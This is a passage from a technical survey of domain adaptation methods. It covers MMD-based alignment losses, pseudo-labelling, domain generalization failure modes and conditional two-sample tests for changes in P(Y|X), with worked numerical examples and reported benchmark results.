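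They also replaced the single kernel with a weighted average of 33 Gaussian kernels, whose width parameters run from 1/256 to 256 times the median distance, each √2 times the last. A mixture is a sensible precaution in training, because a kernel that is far too narrow gives a gradient close to zero. Training alternates between adjusting the kernel weights to make the domains as easy to tell apart as possible and adjusting the network to make them harder to tell apart. Both steps use the linear-time estimate of MMD to save computation.

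The Deep Adaptation Network averaged 72.9% accuracy on Office-31. Versions that aligned only one layer or used only one kernel averaged between 71.1% and 71.5%, so aligning several layers and using several kernels both contributed. The gains were largest where the plain network was weak. Accuracy from Amazon to webcam rose from 61.6% to 68.5%, while accuracy from webcam to SLR stayed at 99.0%.

Long and colleagues trained a classifier to tell source from target and used its accuracy as a measure of the distance between the domains. By this measure, the domains were further apart in the network's features than in the raw inputs, even after training with MMD, apparently because the network had made an existing difference easier for a classifier to find.

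Long and colleagues also suggest that aligning the output layer together with the feature layers reduces both conditional and marginal mismatch. But MMD at the output layer compares the distributions of predictions in the two domains, and these can match even when the predictions are wrong in one domain. The method targets marginal mismatch in the features and leaves in place differences in P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) that do not affect the marginal feature distributions.

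The effect varies between classes. Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Contrastive Adaptation Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, ran the Deep Adaptation Network on VisDA-2017, which has synthetic source images and real target images of 12 categories. Average accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.8%. Accuracy on people rose from 5.6% to 51.5%, but fell on airplanes (72.3% to 68.1%), cars (91.7% to 87.0%) and plants (90.1% to 88.7%).

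### Class-wise MMD and Joint Distribution Adaptation

MMD between whole domains cannot register whether a cluster of target cats lies on the source cats or on the source dogs. Class-wise MMD addresses this by comparing cats with cats and dogs with dogs. The idea is slightly older than Deep Domain Confusion. Long and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer Feature Learning with Joint Distribution Adaptation*, used it to learn a linear map A from fixed features to a smaller number of dimensions. Write m_S and m_T for the average mapped feature vectors of the source and target, and m_S(c) and m_T(c) for the averages within class c. Joint Distribution Adaptation minimises

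‖m_S − m_T‖² + Σ_c ‖m_S(c) − m_T(c)‖²,

plus a penalty on the size of A. The total variance of the mapped data is held fixed, since otherwise A = 0 would make every difference vanish. Computing m_T(c) requires target labels, so the method uses pseudo-labels:

1. Train a classifier on the source and predict a label for every target example.
2. Find the map A that minimises the sum above, with the predictions as target labels.
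3. Train a new classifier on the mapped source data and predict the target labels again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

*A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) notes that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels affects the result. The same sum also works as a loss for deep networks, and *Deep Transfer Network with Joint Distribution Adaptation* (2018) uses it this way to diagnose faults in industrial machines. That paper says the first pseudo-labels probably contain many mistakes and relies on repeated updates to improve them.

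Zhang and Wu (2019) point out in *Discriminative Joint Probability Maximum Mean Discrepancy (DJP-MMD) for Domain Adaptation* that the class terms compare P(X|Y), as a substitute for P(Y|X), which is difficult to compute. Papers on this method often describe the terms as measuring the difference in P(Y|X) itself. The substitution can mislead because P(X|Y) can change under a pure covariate shift, as in target A. With a linear map, the terms also compare only class means. Joint Distribution Adaptation thus targets marginal mismatch and part of the mismatch in P(X|Y).

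Combining whole-domain and class-by-class MMD does not correct for different label shares across domains, and the whole-domain term can do harm when the shares differ. If the features of two classes match perfectly across domains but the label shares differ, the class terms are zero and the whole-domain term is not. The feature map can reduce that term only by moving the classes closer together.

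Later work gave the whole-domain and class-by-class parts different weights. Balanced Distribution Adaptation estimates the weights by training classifiers to separate the domains, one for the whole data and one for each class. Zhang and Wu found that the estimated weights did not reliably improve on equal weights.

### Swapped classes and wrong pseudo-labels

A small example shows how pseudo-labels affect class-wise MMD. Let the feature space contain two points, a and b, one unit apart. In the source, every example of class 0 lies at a and every example of class 1 lies at b. In the target, the classes are swapped, so class 0 lies at b and class 1 at a. Each class makes up half of each domain.

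Half of each domain lies at a and half at b, so whole-domain MMD is zero. With true target labels, class-wise MMD detects the swap. For class 0, it compares a point mass at a with a point mass at b. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, this gives MMD² = 2 − 2 × 0.6065 = 0.787. Class 1 gives the same value, so the sum is 1.574.

If a classifier trained on the source provides the pseudo-labels, it labels every target example wrongly, because it has learned that a means class 0 and b means class 1. The target examples with pseudo-label 0 all lie at a, like the source's class 0, and those with pseudo-label 1 all lie at b, like the source's class 1, so class-wise MMD is zero. Every term in the loss is at its minimum, but target accuracy is zero. Repeating the loop does not help, because the next classifier gives the same labels.

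Pseudo-labels are usually partly right. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, each class term is 0.787 × (1 − e)² in the swapped domains and 0.787 × e² in domains whose classes match.

| Share of wrong pseudo-labels | Class-wise MMD², swapped classes | Class-wise MMD², matching classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.574 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.007 | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.574 |

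When a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, there is still a large gap between the good and the bad alignment. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' argument that class-wise MMD tolerates some label noise because it depends on averages over many examples. But a source-trained classifier's errors are rarely random. Most occur where the target features lie close to the wrong source class, and there the wrong labels also make the class terms small.

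### Joint MMD over layers

The Joint Adaptation Network tries to include labels without a separate labelling step. Long, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks*, compare the joint distribution of the activations in several layers, including the output layer, whose predictions stand in for the labels. The formula for MMD² stays the same except that the kernel value of two examples is now a product over the layers:

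k(x, x') = k₁(z₁, z₁') × k₂(z₂, z₂') × …

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations of x at each layer. Two examples count as similar only if they are similar at every layer, so pairs with different predictions contribute little.

This changes how the loss weighs pairs of examples, but it adds no new condition for a loss of zero, because domains that match at the first aligned layer also match at all later ones. The loss is still zero for the swapped classes, since the model predicts class 0 at a and class 1 at b in both domains. Kang and colleagues make the same criticism, that both MMD and joint MMD can be small while target examples of one class lie on source examples of another. The method tries to align the joint distribution of features and predictions, and does not correct differences between predictions and true target labels.

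The product kernel helped in practice. On Office-31, the Joint Adaptation Network averaged 76.0% accuracy with AlexNet and 84.3% with the much deeper ResNet-50, compared with 72.9% and 80.4% for the Deep Adaptation Network. Long and colleagues also computed joint MMD with the true target labels after training. It was much smaller for the Joint Adaptation Network than for the alternatives, so the alignment had mostly matched the right classes on the domain pairs they tested.

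Their results on ImageCLEF-DA help separate two possible causes of harmful alignment, unequal label shares and misaligned classes. The dataset has three domains, each with 12 classes of 50 images, so label shares are equal across domains. With ResNet-50, the Deep Adaptation Network still did worse than training on source labels alone on three of six transfers. On two of them, the gap was 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points, several times the reported standard errors. Unequal label shares cannot explain this, which leaves misaligned classes as one plausible cause. The Joint Adaptation Network beat source-only training on all six transfers.

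### Weighted MMD for unequal label shares

*Mind the Class Weight Bias* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2017) addresses differences in label shares between domains. In its digit data, 0 and 1 are especially common in USPS postal digits, and 1 and 2 in SVHN house numbers. When label shares differ, ordinary MMD is positive even if each class has the same distribution in both domains, and training can reduce it by pushing target examples into whichever classes are more common in the source.

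Weighted MMD weights each source example of class c by α_c, the share of class c in the target divided by its share in the source, and then compares the weighted source mean embedding with the target's. If class 1 makes up 0.5 of the source and 0.9 of the target, the weights are 1.8 for class 1 and 0.2 for class 0. If the two classes lie at points a and b in both domains, ordinary MMD² is 0.4² × 0.787 = 0.126, where 0.787 is the squared distance between the embeddings of a and b, and weighted MMD² is zero.

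The target class shares are unknown, so Yan and colleagues estimate them by counting pseudo-labels. Each training cycle predicts the target's class probabilities, assigns labels and recomputes the weights, then updates the network. The loss also includes a classification term for the pseudo-labelled target examples. If the classifier puts 70% of the target in class 1 when the true share is 90%, the weights on class 1 are too small, and a weighted MMD² of 0.2² × 0.787 = 0.031 remains even though the features are already right. The method of Tachet des Combes and colleagues uses the source confusion table to correct for the classifier's typical errors, which counting predictions does not do.

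Yan and colleagues report that weighted MMD beat ordinary MMD across several network architectures and datasets. Weighted MMD targets the marginal mismatch that remains once label shares are equal. It cannot detect swapped classes. In that example, each class has half of the pseudo-labels, so all the weights are 1 and weighted MMD equals ordinary MMD.

### Contrast between classes

Kang and colleagues add a term that rewards separation. Write D(c, c') for the MMD² between source examples of class c and target examples with pseudo-label c'. For M classes, their contrastive domain discrepancy is

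(1/M) Σ_c D(c, c) − (1/(M(M − 1))) Σ_{c ≠ c'} D(c, c').

Training reduces the first sum, which brings each class together across domains, and increases the second, which pushes different classes apart. Each class has equal weight regardless of its size, so differences in label proportions between domains do not raise the loss.

The method obtains its pseudo-labels by clustering the target examples. It starts one cluster per class at that class's centre in the source, then repeatedly assigns each target example to the nearest cluster and moves the centres. On two of the transfers it also drops target examples far from their cluster centre, and classes with too few remaining examples. The network then trains for a number of steps before the next clustering. Each training batch contains examples of the same classes from both domains, because a random batch may contain a class from only one domain,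 and no class-wise MMD can be computed for that class.

On Office-31 with ResNet-50, the method averaged 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.5% without the separation term. On VisDA-2017 with a deeper ResNet, it averaged 87.2% with the term and 83.9% without it. Replacing the clustering with the network's own predictions at every step lowered accuracy to 88.1% on Office-31 and 77.5% on VisDA-2017, so the quality of the pseudo-labels mattered more on the harder dataset.

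Another comparison shows how much the contrastive discrepancy improves on training with pseudo-labels directly. On four harder Office-31 transfers, the first clustering labelled 79.8% of the target images correctly on average. Training on updated pseudo-labels as if they were true labels gave 83.4% accuracy, while using them in the contrastive discrepancy instead gave 86.1%.

Kang and colleagues also tracked the discrepancy computed with true target labels on one Office-31 transfer. It fell steadily when the network trained on the pseudo-label version, but with the Joint Adaptation Network it fell briefly and then stayed high. This is good evidence that the pseudo-labels were adequate on that transfer, but the starting point was favourable. With the swapped classes, clusters that start at the source centres reproduce the wrong labels, and the contrastive discrepancy falls as low as it would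 under perfect alignment.

### DJP-MMD and the joint distribution

Zhang and Wu object that Joint Distribution Adaptation adds a marginal term to a class term, whereas a joint distribution is a product, P(X|Y) P(Y). Their DJP-MMD therefore multiplies each class mean by the share of the class before comparing:

Σ_c ‖p_S(c) m_S(c) − p_T(c) m_T(c)‖²,

where p_S(c) and p_T(c) are the label shares, with p_T(c) taken from pseudo-labels. It then subtracts a multiple of the same expression for pairs of different classes, which plays the same role as the separation term of Kang and colleagues. If the class means are replaced by mean embeddings, the sum above is exactly MMD between the joint distributions of features and labels, with a kernel for labels that is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise.

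Comparing joint distributions is more principled, but it is not obviously a better training loss. The measure targets differences in P(X|Y) and P(Y) together, and depends on pseudo-labels for both. When class proportions differ between domains, the sum over classes is positive even if every class matches perfectly. With a linear map, training can reduce this remaining value only by moving class means towards the origin. Zhang and Wu nevertheless report better results than with the older sums on six image datasets.

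The two-point example gives a value for each loss when the pseudo-labels come from the source classifier. The joint MMD row uses the label kernel just described.

| Loss | Classes match, equal shares | Classes swapped, equal shares | Classes match, shares 0.5 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-domain MMD² | 0 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Whole-domain plus class-wise MMD² | 0 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Weighted MMD² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
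| Joint MMD² on features and labels | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Contrastive discrepancy | −0.787 | −0.787 | −0.787 |

Target accuracy is 100% in the first and third columns and 0% in the second. The losses differ on the third column because they treat label shares differently. None of them distinguishes the first column from the second.

### Spread within and between classes

Bringing the means of a class together could also blur the boundaries between classes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, study this for class-wise MMD with a linear map. For one class with n_S source and n_T target examples, they prove

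‖m_S − m_T‖² = (n_S + n_T)/(n_S n_T) × (V − W).

V is the sum of squared distances of all the examples from their common mean. W is the same sum measured from the mean of each example's own domain, so it captures the spread of the class within each domain. Wang and colleagues conclude from the minus sign before W that reducing MMD shrinks V but enlarges W. Total variance is fixed in Joint Distribution Adaptation, so more variance within classes leaves less between them, and the classes begin to overlap.

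The identity is correct, but it does not imply a larger W. For example, a class might have source values 0 and 2 and target values 4 and 6. The means are then 1 and 5, V is 20, W is 4, and the squared difference in means is 16, as the formula requires. Moving the target values to 0 and 2 reduces V to 4 and the difference in means to zero but leaves W at 4, so the class has not spread out. Stretching the original values around each domain's mean, to −1 and 3 for the source and 3 and 7 for the target, raises V to 32 and W to 16 but leaves the difference in means unchanged.

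The warning is still partly justified, but for a different reason. Fixing the total variance makes the method favour directions in which the class gaps are small relative to that variance. Suppose that in one direction the two class means are 4 apart and the variance within each class is 1, while in a second direction the class means coincide and the variance within each class is 25. If the domains differ by 1 in both directions, the sum that Joint Distribution Adaptation minimises is 3 in both. The total variances are 5.25 and 25.25, so the ratio of the sum to the total variance is 0.57 in the first direction and 0.12 in the second. The method therefore favours the second direction, which has the lower ratio but does not separate the classes.

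Wang and colleagues propose two remedies, one that limits the spread within classes and one that rewards distance between classes. Across 12 transfers with hand-designed image features, these averaged 55.2% and 56.2% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for Joint Distribution Adaptation. Part of the gap may come from their stronger method of assigning labels and their grid search for parameter values. However, when they compared versions using the same classifier, the new ones beat the original MMD on nearly all transfers.

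### Invariance and domains unseen in training

All of these losses use unlabelled target data. In domain generalization, a related problem, the model trains on several labelled domains and must work on a new one that it has never seen, so a loss can only make the training domains resemble each other. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, examined whether such invariance helps. They measured it by how badly a linear classifier separates the domains from the features, and divided the error on new domains into four parts:

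- The model does not fit the training domains.
- The features of the new domain do not separate its classes.
- The features separate the classes in each domain, but no single classifier works for all domains.
- Such a classifier exists, but training did not find it.

The error on new domains is provably zero if the training error is zero and the features within each class have the same distribution in all domains, old and new. Matching only the whole feature distribution is not enough, because classes can swap places in feature space between domains without changing the overall distribution.

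Their experiments used two datasets with equal label shares. On a coloured version of the MNIST digits, all the methods made the training domains indistinguishable, but the new domains remained easy to tell apart, and error on them was usually above 80%. One method, based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (a kernel measure closely related to MMD), avoided this with the right penalty strength and reached an error of 9%. Stronger penalties made its features collapse, as Tzeng and colleagues had warned for large λ.

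Camelyon17 contains patches of lymph-node images from five hospitals, labelled by whether they show tumour tissue. Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation on this dataset between invariance and error on new hospitals. Even ordinary training made the hospitals harder to distinguish after a few epochs, while the features often became worse at separating the classes in the new hospitals.

Galstyan and colleagues then trained only a linear classifier on the fixed features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The hospitals were easy to tell apart in these features, but the error on the test hospital was 7.0%, against 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. Good accuracy on a new domain thus did not require invariance. The comparison does not isolate the effect of invariance, because the two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, and they call the causal link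 between invariance and poor features unclear. They did not test an MMD loss, but one of their methods, DeepCORAL, penalises differences in means and covariances, which is close to what MMD measures with a wide kernel in high dimension.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) gives invariance a similar role in theory. Generalization requires a classifier that is optimal on the training domains, and the paper treats invariant features as an additional constraint that should never be met at the expense of that optimality. This supports using a modest λ and stopping if source accuracy starts to fall.

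How much an MMD loss improves accuracy also depends on the network it is applied to. On Office-31, the Deep Adaptation Network's gain over source-only training was 2.8 percentage points with AlexNet and 4.3 with ResNet-50, while the Joint Adaptation Network's gain was 5.9 with AlexNet and 8.2 with ResNet-50. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-50 without any alignment raised accuracy by 6.0 points, about as much as the best MMD loss added to AlexNet. Both networks are small and old by 2026 standards, so these gains are a poor guide to what the same losses would add to a large pretrained model.

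## Measuring change in the label given the input

The training losses in the previous section compare feature distributions, for whole domains or class by class. Measuring a change in P(Y|X), the label probabilities for a given input, requires labels from both domains. Pseudo-labels cannot replace missing target labels here, because a classifier predicts the same label for the same input in either domain. In target B of the two-target example, where the true label probabilities are reversed, a comparison based on the source classifier's predictions would find no difference.

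The same photograph rarely occurs in both domains, so even with labels the analyst must estimate P(Y|X) by regression, which uses the labels of similar inputs. The measured change therefore depends on how well the regression works.

A permutation test on P(X) keeps its false alarm rate whatever the distributions are and still has power against many real differences. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that no test of P(Y|X) can do both when the inputs are continuous. If a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below α for every pair of domains with equal P(Y|X), its power is at most α against every pair in which P(Y|X) differs.

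Detecting a change in P(Y|X) from finite samples requires further assumptions. Suppose a line is divided into a billion thin strips. Source inputs almost always fall in even-numbered strips and target inputs in odd-numbered ones, and in both domains the label is 0 in even strips and 1 in odd strips. P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, but a thousand points from each look exactly as if the inputs had the same smooth distribution and every label had flipped from 0 to 1. A test that avoids a false alarm here would therefore miss a real flip too. Practical methods usually assume that P(Y|X) changes smoothly with the input or that the ratio of the two input densities is easy to estimate.

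### Why joint MMD does not isolate P(Y|X)

The simplest way to include labels is joint MMD, which applies the usual formula to pairs (x, y) with the kernel k(x, x') × ℓ(y, y'). Here the input kernel k is Gaussian with width 1, and the label kernel ℓ is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise. The two targets compare with the source as follows.

| | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X=0, Y=0) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
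| P(X=0, Y=1) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| P(X=1, Y=0) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| P(X=1, Y=1) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Joint MMD² from the source | 0 | 0.227 | 0.252 |
| Accuracy of "predict Y = X" | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Joint MMD detects the change in target B, which MMD on the inputs cannot do. But it has nearly the same value for target A, where P(Y|X) has not changed and the classifier loses no accuracy. If the share of ones in target A rises from 90% to 95%, joint MMD² rises to 0.288 and exceeds its value for target B, while accuracy stays at 90%. The joint distribution is the product of P(X) and P(Y|X), so joint MMD detects a change in either factor without distinguishing between them.

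### Three levels of conditional MMD

A measure of change in P(Y|X) must remove the difference in P(X). Moskvichev and colleagues show that earlier kernel methods do this in three ways, which they arrange as levels of a single family called conditional MMD (CMMD).

The building block is the conditional mean embedding, the average of the label kernel functions over the labels that occur with an input x:

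μ_S(x) = E_S[ℓ(Y, ·) | X = x],

and likewise μ_T(x) for the target. With the equality kernel on labels, μ_S(x) is just the list of label probabilities at x. The conditional mean operator C_S collects all of these into one linear map, which takes the kernel function k(x, ·) of an input and returns μ_S(x). If the inputs also take a few separate values and have an equality kernel, C_S is the table of conditional probabilities, with one column per input.

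Let R be an input distribution shared by both domains, a mixture of the source's P(X) and the target's P(X). The levels are:

- Level 0: CMMD₀² = ‖C_S − C_T‖², the squared distance between the two operators.
- Level 1: CMMD₁² = E_R ‖μ_S(X) − μ_T(X)‖², the squared distance between the label distributions at each input, averaged over R.
- Level 2: CMMD₂² is the joint MMD² between two artificial domains. One pairs inputs from R with labels from the source's P(Y|X), and the other pairs inputs from R with labels from the target's P(Y|X).

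For target A, all three are zero because P(Y|X) is the same as in the source. For target B, the label probabilities at each input change from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1) or the reverse. The squared distance is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 at both inputs, so CMMD₁² is 1.28. With the Gaussian kernel on inputs, CMMD₀² is 6.51 and CMMD₂² is 0.252. CMMD₂² equals the joint MMD² because target B has the same P(X) as the source.

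One formula covers all the levels. Write Δ = C_S − C_T. Then

CMMD_s² = Σ_i σ_i^s ‖Δφ_i‖²,

where the φ_i are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the input kernel's function space and σ_i is the average of φ_i(X)² over R. Directions along which the inputs vary little have a small σ_i, and each higher level shrinks their contribution further. The level s need not be a whole number. In target B only one direction matters, the contrast between the inputs 0 and 1. Its σ is (1 − 0.6065)/2 = 0.197, so each step up a level multiplies the value by 0.197. For any kernel with k(x, x) = 1, Moskvichev and colleagues prove that CMMD₂² ≤ CMMD₁² ≤ CMMD₀².

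The levels differ most in how they weight rare inputs. With equality kernels, a gap in label probabilities at an input of probability p has weight 1 at level 0, p at level 1 and p² at level 2. The paper illustrates this with three models of a binary label and three inputs of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The table gives the error in each model's probability of label 1 at each input.

| Model | Error at the three inputs | CMMD₀² | CMMD₁² | CMMD₂² |
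|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.0092 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.0026 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

A different model is closest at each level. Model 3 is wrong only at the rarest input, so it is the farthest at level 0 and the closest at level 2.

Level 1 is the natural choice for someone who cares about accuracy, because accuracy is also an average over inputs with weight p. Setting R to the target's P(X) weights inputs as they occur where the model is used. However, Level 1 doesn't show whether accuracy rises or falls. If the probabilities of label 1 move from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0 and 1, the classifier's accuracy rises to 100%. If they move to 0.2 and 0.8, it falls to 80%. CMMD₁² is 0.02 in both cases.

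### Estimating the conditional embeddings

The standard estimator is kernel ridge regression. For n source examples it predicts

μ_S(x) ≈ Σ_i β_i(x) ℓ(y_i, ·), with weights β(x) = (K + λnI)⁻¹ k(x).

K is the table of kernel values between all source inputs, k(x) lists the kernel values between those inputs and x, and I is the identity matrix. Labels of inputs similar to x get large weights. The penalty λ keeps the regression from fitting every label exactly, but also pulls the estimates towards zero. The analyst fits the target in the same way and, for level 1, averages the squared distance between the two fits over the pooled inputs.

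The penalty's pull towards zero can look like a change in P(Y|X). With an equality kernel on inputs, the regression multiplies the observed label frequencies at x by p/(p + λ), where p is the share of the domain's sample at x. When λ = 0.1, a value that Moskvichev and colleagues use in several experiments, this factor is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 at both inputs in the source. In target A, it is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 at X = 0 and 0.9 at X = 1. The source and target A have the same label frequencies before shrinking but not afterwards, so the estimate of CMMD₁² for target A is 0.030 even with unlimited data. The estimate for target B is 0.889 instead of 1.28, which is still far from the estimate for target A. However, a small positive estimate may reflect only the penalty and the difference in P(X).

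The bias disappears if λ falls towards zero as the sample grows, but λ must fall slowly. The paper suggests a rate of n^(−1/4), which is still 0.1 at n = 10,000. The regression also inverts an n × n matrix, so its running time grows with the cube of the sample size.

Moskvichev and colleagues add a second estimator that also models which domain an example comes from. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a pooled example with input x comes from the source. With equal sample sizes, e(x) for target A is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 at X = 0 and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 at X = 1. The method starts with the label model's source prediction for every pooled example, and for source examples it adds the prediction error divided by e(x). Suppose the label model estimates the source's P(Y=1|X=0) as 0.5 when the true value is 0.1. Source examples at X = 0 have an average error of −0.4 and make up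 83% of the pool there, so the average correction is 0.83 × (−0.4/0.83) = −0.4, which brings the estimate to 0.1. If the label model is already right, the errors average zero, and a wrong propensity score doesn't bias the estimate.

The method does the same for the target with 1 − e(x), subtracts, and fits one regression to the differences. This estimator is doubly robust, but its guarantee is slightly weaker than usual because it requires the product of the two models' errors to shrink faster than λ.

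Fitting the difference directly helps when each P(Y|X) is complicated but the change is simple. In one experiment, the label in the first domain is cos(4πx) + 0.5x² plus noise, and in the second it is cos(4πx) plus noise. The input kernel can represent only quadratic functions, so it can fit the difference, 0.5x², but not the cosine. With 500 examples per domain, the doubly robust estimate followed the true difference much more closely than the standard one. Its test power also rose towards 100% much faster at levels 1 and 2, but both estimators did poorly at level 0. The conditions were favourable because the analysts knew the exact propensity score.

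### Overlap and resampling

All of this requires overlap, meaning that every input must be possible in both domains, so that e(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Where one domain has no data, there is no evidence about its P(Y|X), but the regression still returns an estimate. In the example with equality kernels, p is zero in the domain without data, so the estimated label frequencies are zero, and the comparison shows a large change where there is no evidence of one. Near-violations are also a problem because the doubly robust method divides by e(x), and a score of 0.001 multiplies a single prediction error by a thousand. A large marginal mismatch therefore makes conditional mismatch hard to measure. The source photographs and target cartoons from the first section would nearly violate overlap, since a classifier could tell almost every picture's domain.

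An ordinary permutation test is valid only if the two joint distributions are equal under the null hypothesis. When P(X) differs, they are unequal even if P(Y|X) is the same. Suppose we have 100 examples from the source and 100 from target A, with sample frequencies that match their distributions exactly. The pool has 60 zeros, of which 50 come from the source. After uniform shuffling, each group has 30 zeros and 70 ones on average. The shrinkage factors then match, and with enough data the shuffled estimates cluster near zero. The original estimate of 0.030 is much larger than these, so the test falsely detects a change in P(Y|X).

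Moskvichev and colleagues solve this by drawing the tags "source" and "target" with probabilities given by e(x) while keeping both sample sizes fixed. In the example, the resampled source then contains about 50 zeros, as the real one does. Under the null hypothesis, the label carries no further information about the domain once the input is known, so the resampled data sets are as likely as the real one. The test therefore keeps its false alarm rate at every sample size with any of the estimators, even though they are biased. The proof assumes that e(x) is known, so the exact guarantee no longer applies when an analyst has to estimate it, as with photographs.

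### What the levels detect in experiments

Moskvichev and colleagues tested the levels on artificial data, usually with 100 examples per domain, 200 resamples and 200 repetitions. In one setting, the inputs were normally distributed with variance 0.75 and a mean that varied from −1 to 1. The average label was exp(−0.5x²) sin(2x) in one domain and x in the other. These curves differ by less than 0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1 and by 2.1 at x = 2. When the inputs centred on 0, where the curves are close, levels 1 and 2 lost power and level 0 kept more of its power. But when they increased the number of input and label dimensions, power fell at every level, fastest at level 0 and slowest at level 2.

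Two further settings confirm that the best level depends on where the change lies. In both, the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and cluster around 0.5. In the setting where the conditional means agree at 0.5 and separate towards the edges, levels 0 and 0.5 had the most power. In the other, where the change is large at the centre, level 0 had the least power, and power rose up to level 1.5. Because an analyst rarely knows the location of the change in advance, the paper proposes using part of the data to choose the level whose estimate exceeds its rejection threshold by the most standard deviations. With 20% of the data set aside for the choice, this method did better than always using level 2 and worse than always using level 0 in the first setting. With many dimensions, it hardly improved on a random choice.

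Their test on real data uses MNIST, with the digit as the conditioning variable and the image as the outcome, so it compares P(X|Y), the easier case. When one domain had more low digits, all three levels kept the false alarm rate near 5%. When the second domain also favoured brighter images, power approached 100% as the samples grew, with no visible difference between levels.

### Other tests of P(Y|X)

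Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, estimate the level 1 measure without a regression, by comparing labels at nearby inputs. The running time is close to linear in the sample size, and the null distribution is approximately normal. But the test needs labels from both distributions at the same inputs, which rules out most comparisons between domains, where each photograph has a label from only one. It does suit checking whether a model's stated probabilities match the true labels, because the analyst can draw an artificial label from those probabilities for every input. In that use, its power was comparable to that of an earlier kernel test on classification and significantly higher on regression.

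Other tests replace the regression with a density ratio. P(Y|X) is the same in both domains exactly when

P_T(x, y) = r(x) P_S(x, y), with r(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x).

For target A, the weights r are 0.2 at X = 0 and 1.8 at X = 1, and applying them to the source column of the joint table gives target A's column. For target B, both weights are 1, so the joint MMD² stays at 0.252. Lee and colleagues build kernel and classifier tests on this identity. They also show how to convert any test of conditional independence into a test for change in P(Y|X), by testing whether the label and the domain are independent given the input.

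Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, use the density ratio r to set the probabilities of the permutations instead of weighting the examples, because weighting reduces the effective sample size. Their test controls its false alarm rate exactly if r is known. If r is estimated, they bound the increase in the false alarm rate by the estimation error.

*A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) tests at which inputs P(Y|X) has changed, which a single number doesn't show. The method fits a kernel ridge regression to each domain and rejects equality at x when the two fits differ by more than their confidence bounds allow. The guarantee holds for finite samples, even when the data arrive in sequence and depend on each other, but it assumes that the true relation belongs to a known class of smooth functions. The constants that describe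 this class are unknown in practice, so Massiani and colleagues replace them with a bootstrap that they call heuristic.

A less demanding check comes from *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026). Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put error margins around its predictions, and the weighted version reweights those errors to account for a change in P(X). The check compares the weighted source errors with the errors on a small labelled target sample. If they differ significantly, either P(Y|X) has changed or the weights are wrong. A failure to reject is only weak evidence that P(Y|X) is unchanged, because the check can't detect changes that leave the distribution of errors the same. When the target sample is much smaller than the source sample, the test's power depends mainly on the target sample's size.

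The newest methods use generative models. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) trains a model of the labels in one domain and compares its output with real labels from the other at the same inputs. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (Zhu and Zhao, November 2026) proposes a test based on flow matching, which trains a network to give the average velocity that carries random noise to real data. Under regularity conditions, P(Y|X) is equal in two domains exactly when their velocities agree for almost every input. The test trains one network to predict the velocity from the pooled data and another to predict the domain, then multiplies their prediction errors. If P(Y|X) is the same, this product averages zero at every point, which the test checks with a kernel statistic. The statistic is approximately normal under the null hypothesis, so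 the test needs no resampling. The test requires the inputs of the two domains to overlap and both networks to converge, with the product of their estimation errors shrinking faster than 1/√n.

Zhu and Zhao ran simulations with 2,000 examples per domain, 500 repetitions and numerical labels, using two designs from the generative-model paper. P(X) differed between the domains in every simulation. The table shows rejection rates in percent for 100 input dimensions and one label dimension.

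| Test | Design 1: no change | Mean label shifts by 0.2 | Mean label shifts by 0.5 | Design 2: no change | Noise in the label doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 5.6 | 62.4 | 100 | 6.4 | 58.4 |
| Generative, diffusion model | 2.4 | 3.2 | 16.2 | 6.8 | 50.8 |
| Generative, mixture model | 3.8 | 5.4 | 38.2 | 3.4 | 26.8 |
| Density ratio, linear classifier | 2.6 | 32.2 | 94.0 | 47.4 | 48.0 |

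Flow matching has the highest power in this table, although its inventors ran the comparison. With three label dimensions, the diffusion version did better on the noise change, at 100% against 56.6%. A poor fit can cause false rejections. The density-ratio test, an earlier method by Hu and Lei, rejected in 47.4% of the runs of the second design in which P(Y|X) had not changed. In the generative-model paper's own simulations, a version with a more flexible classifier rejected a true null hypothesis in 4.8% of runs when both domains had the same P(X) and in 39.8% when P(X) differed. An analyst who used that version to check whether a shift was only a covariate shift would often detect a concept shift that had not occurred.

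### Joint tests on 137.5 million rows

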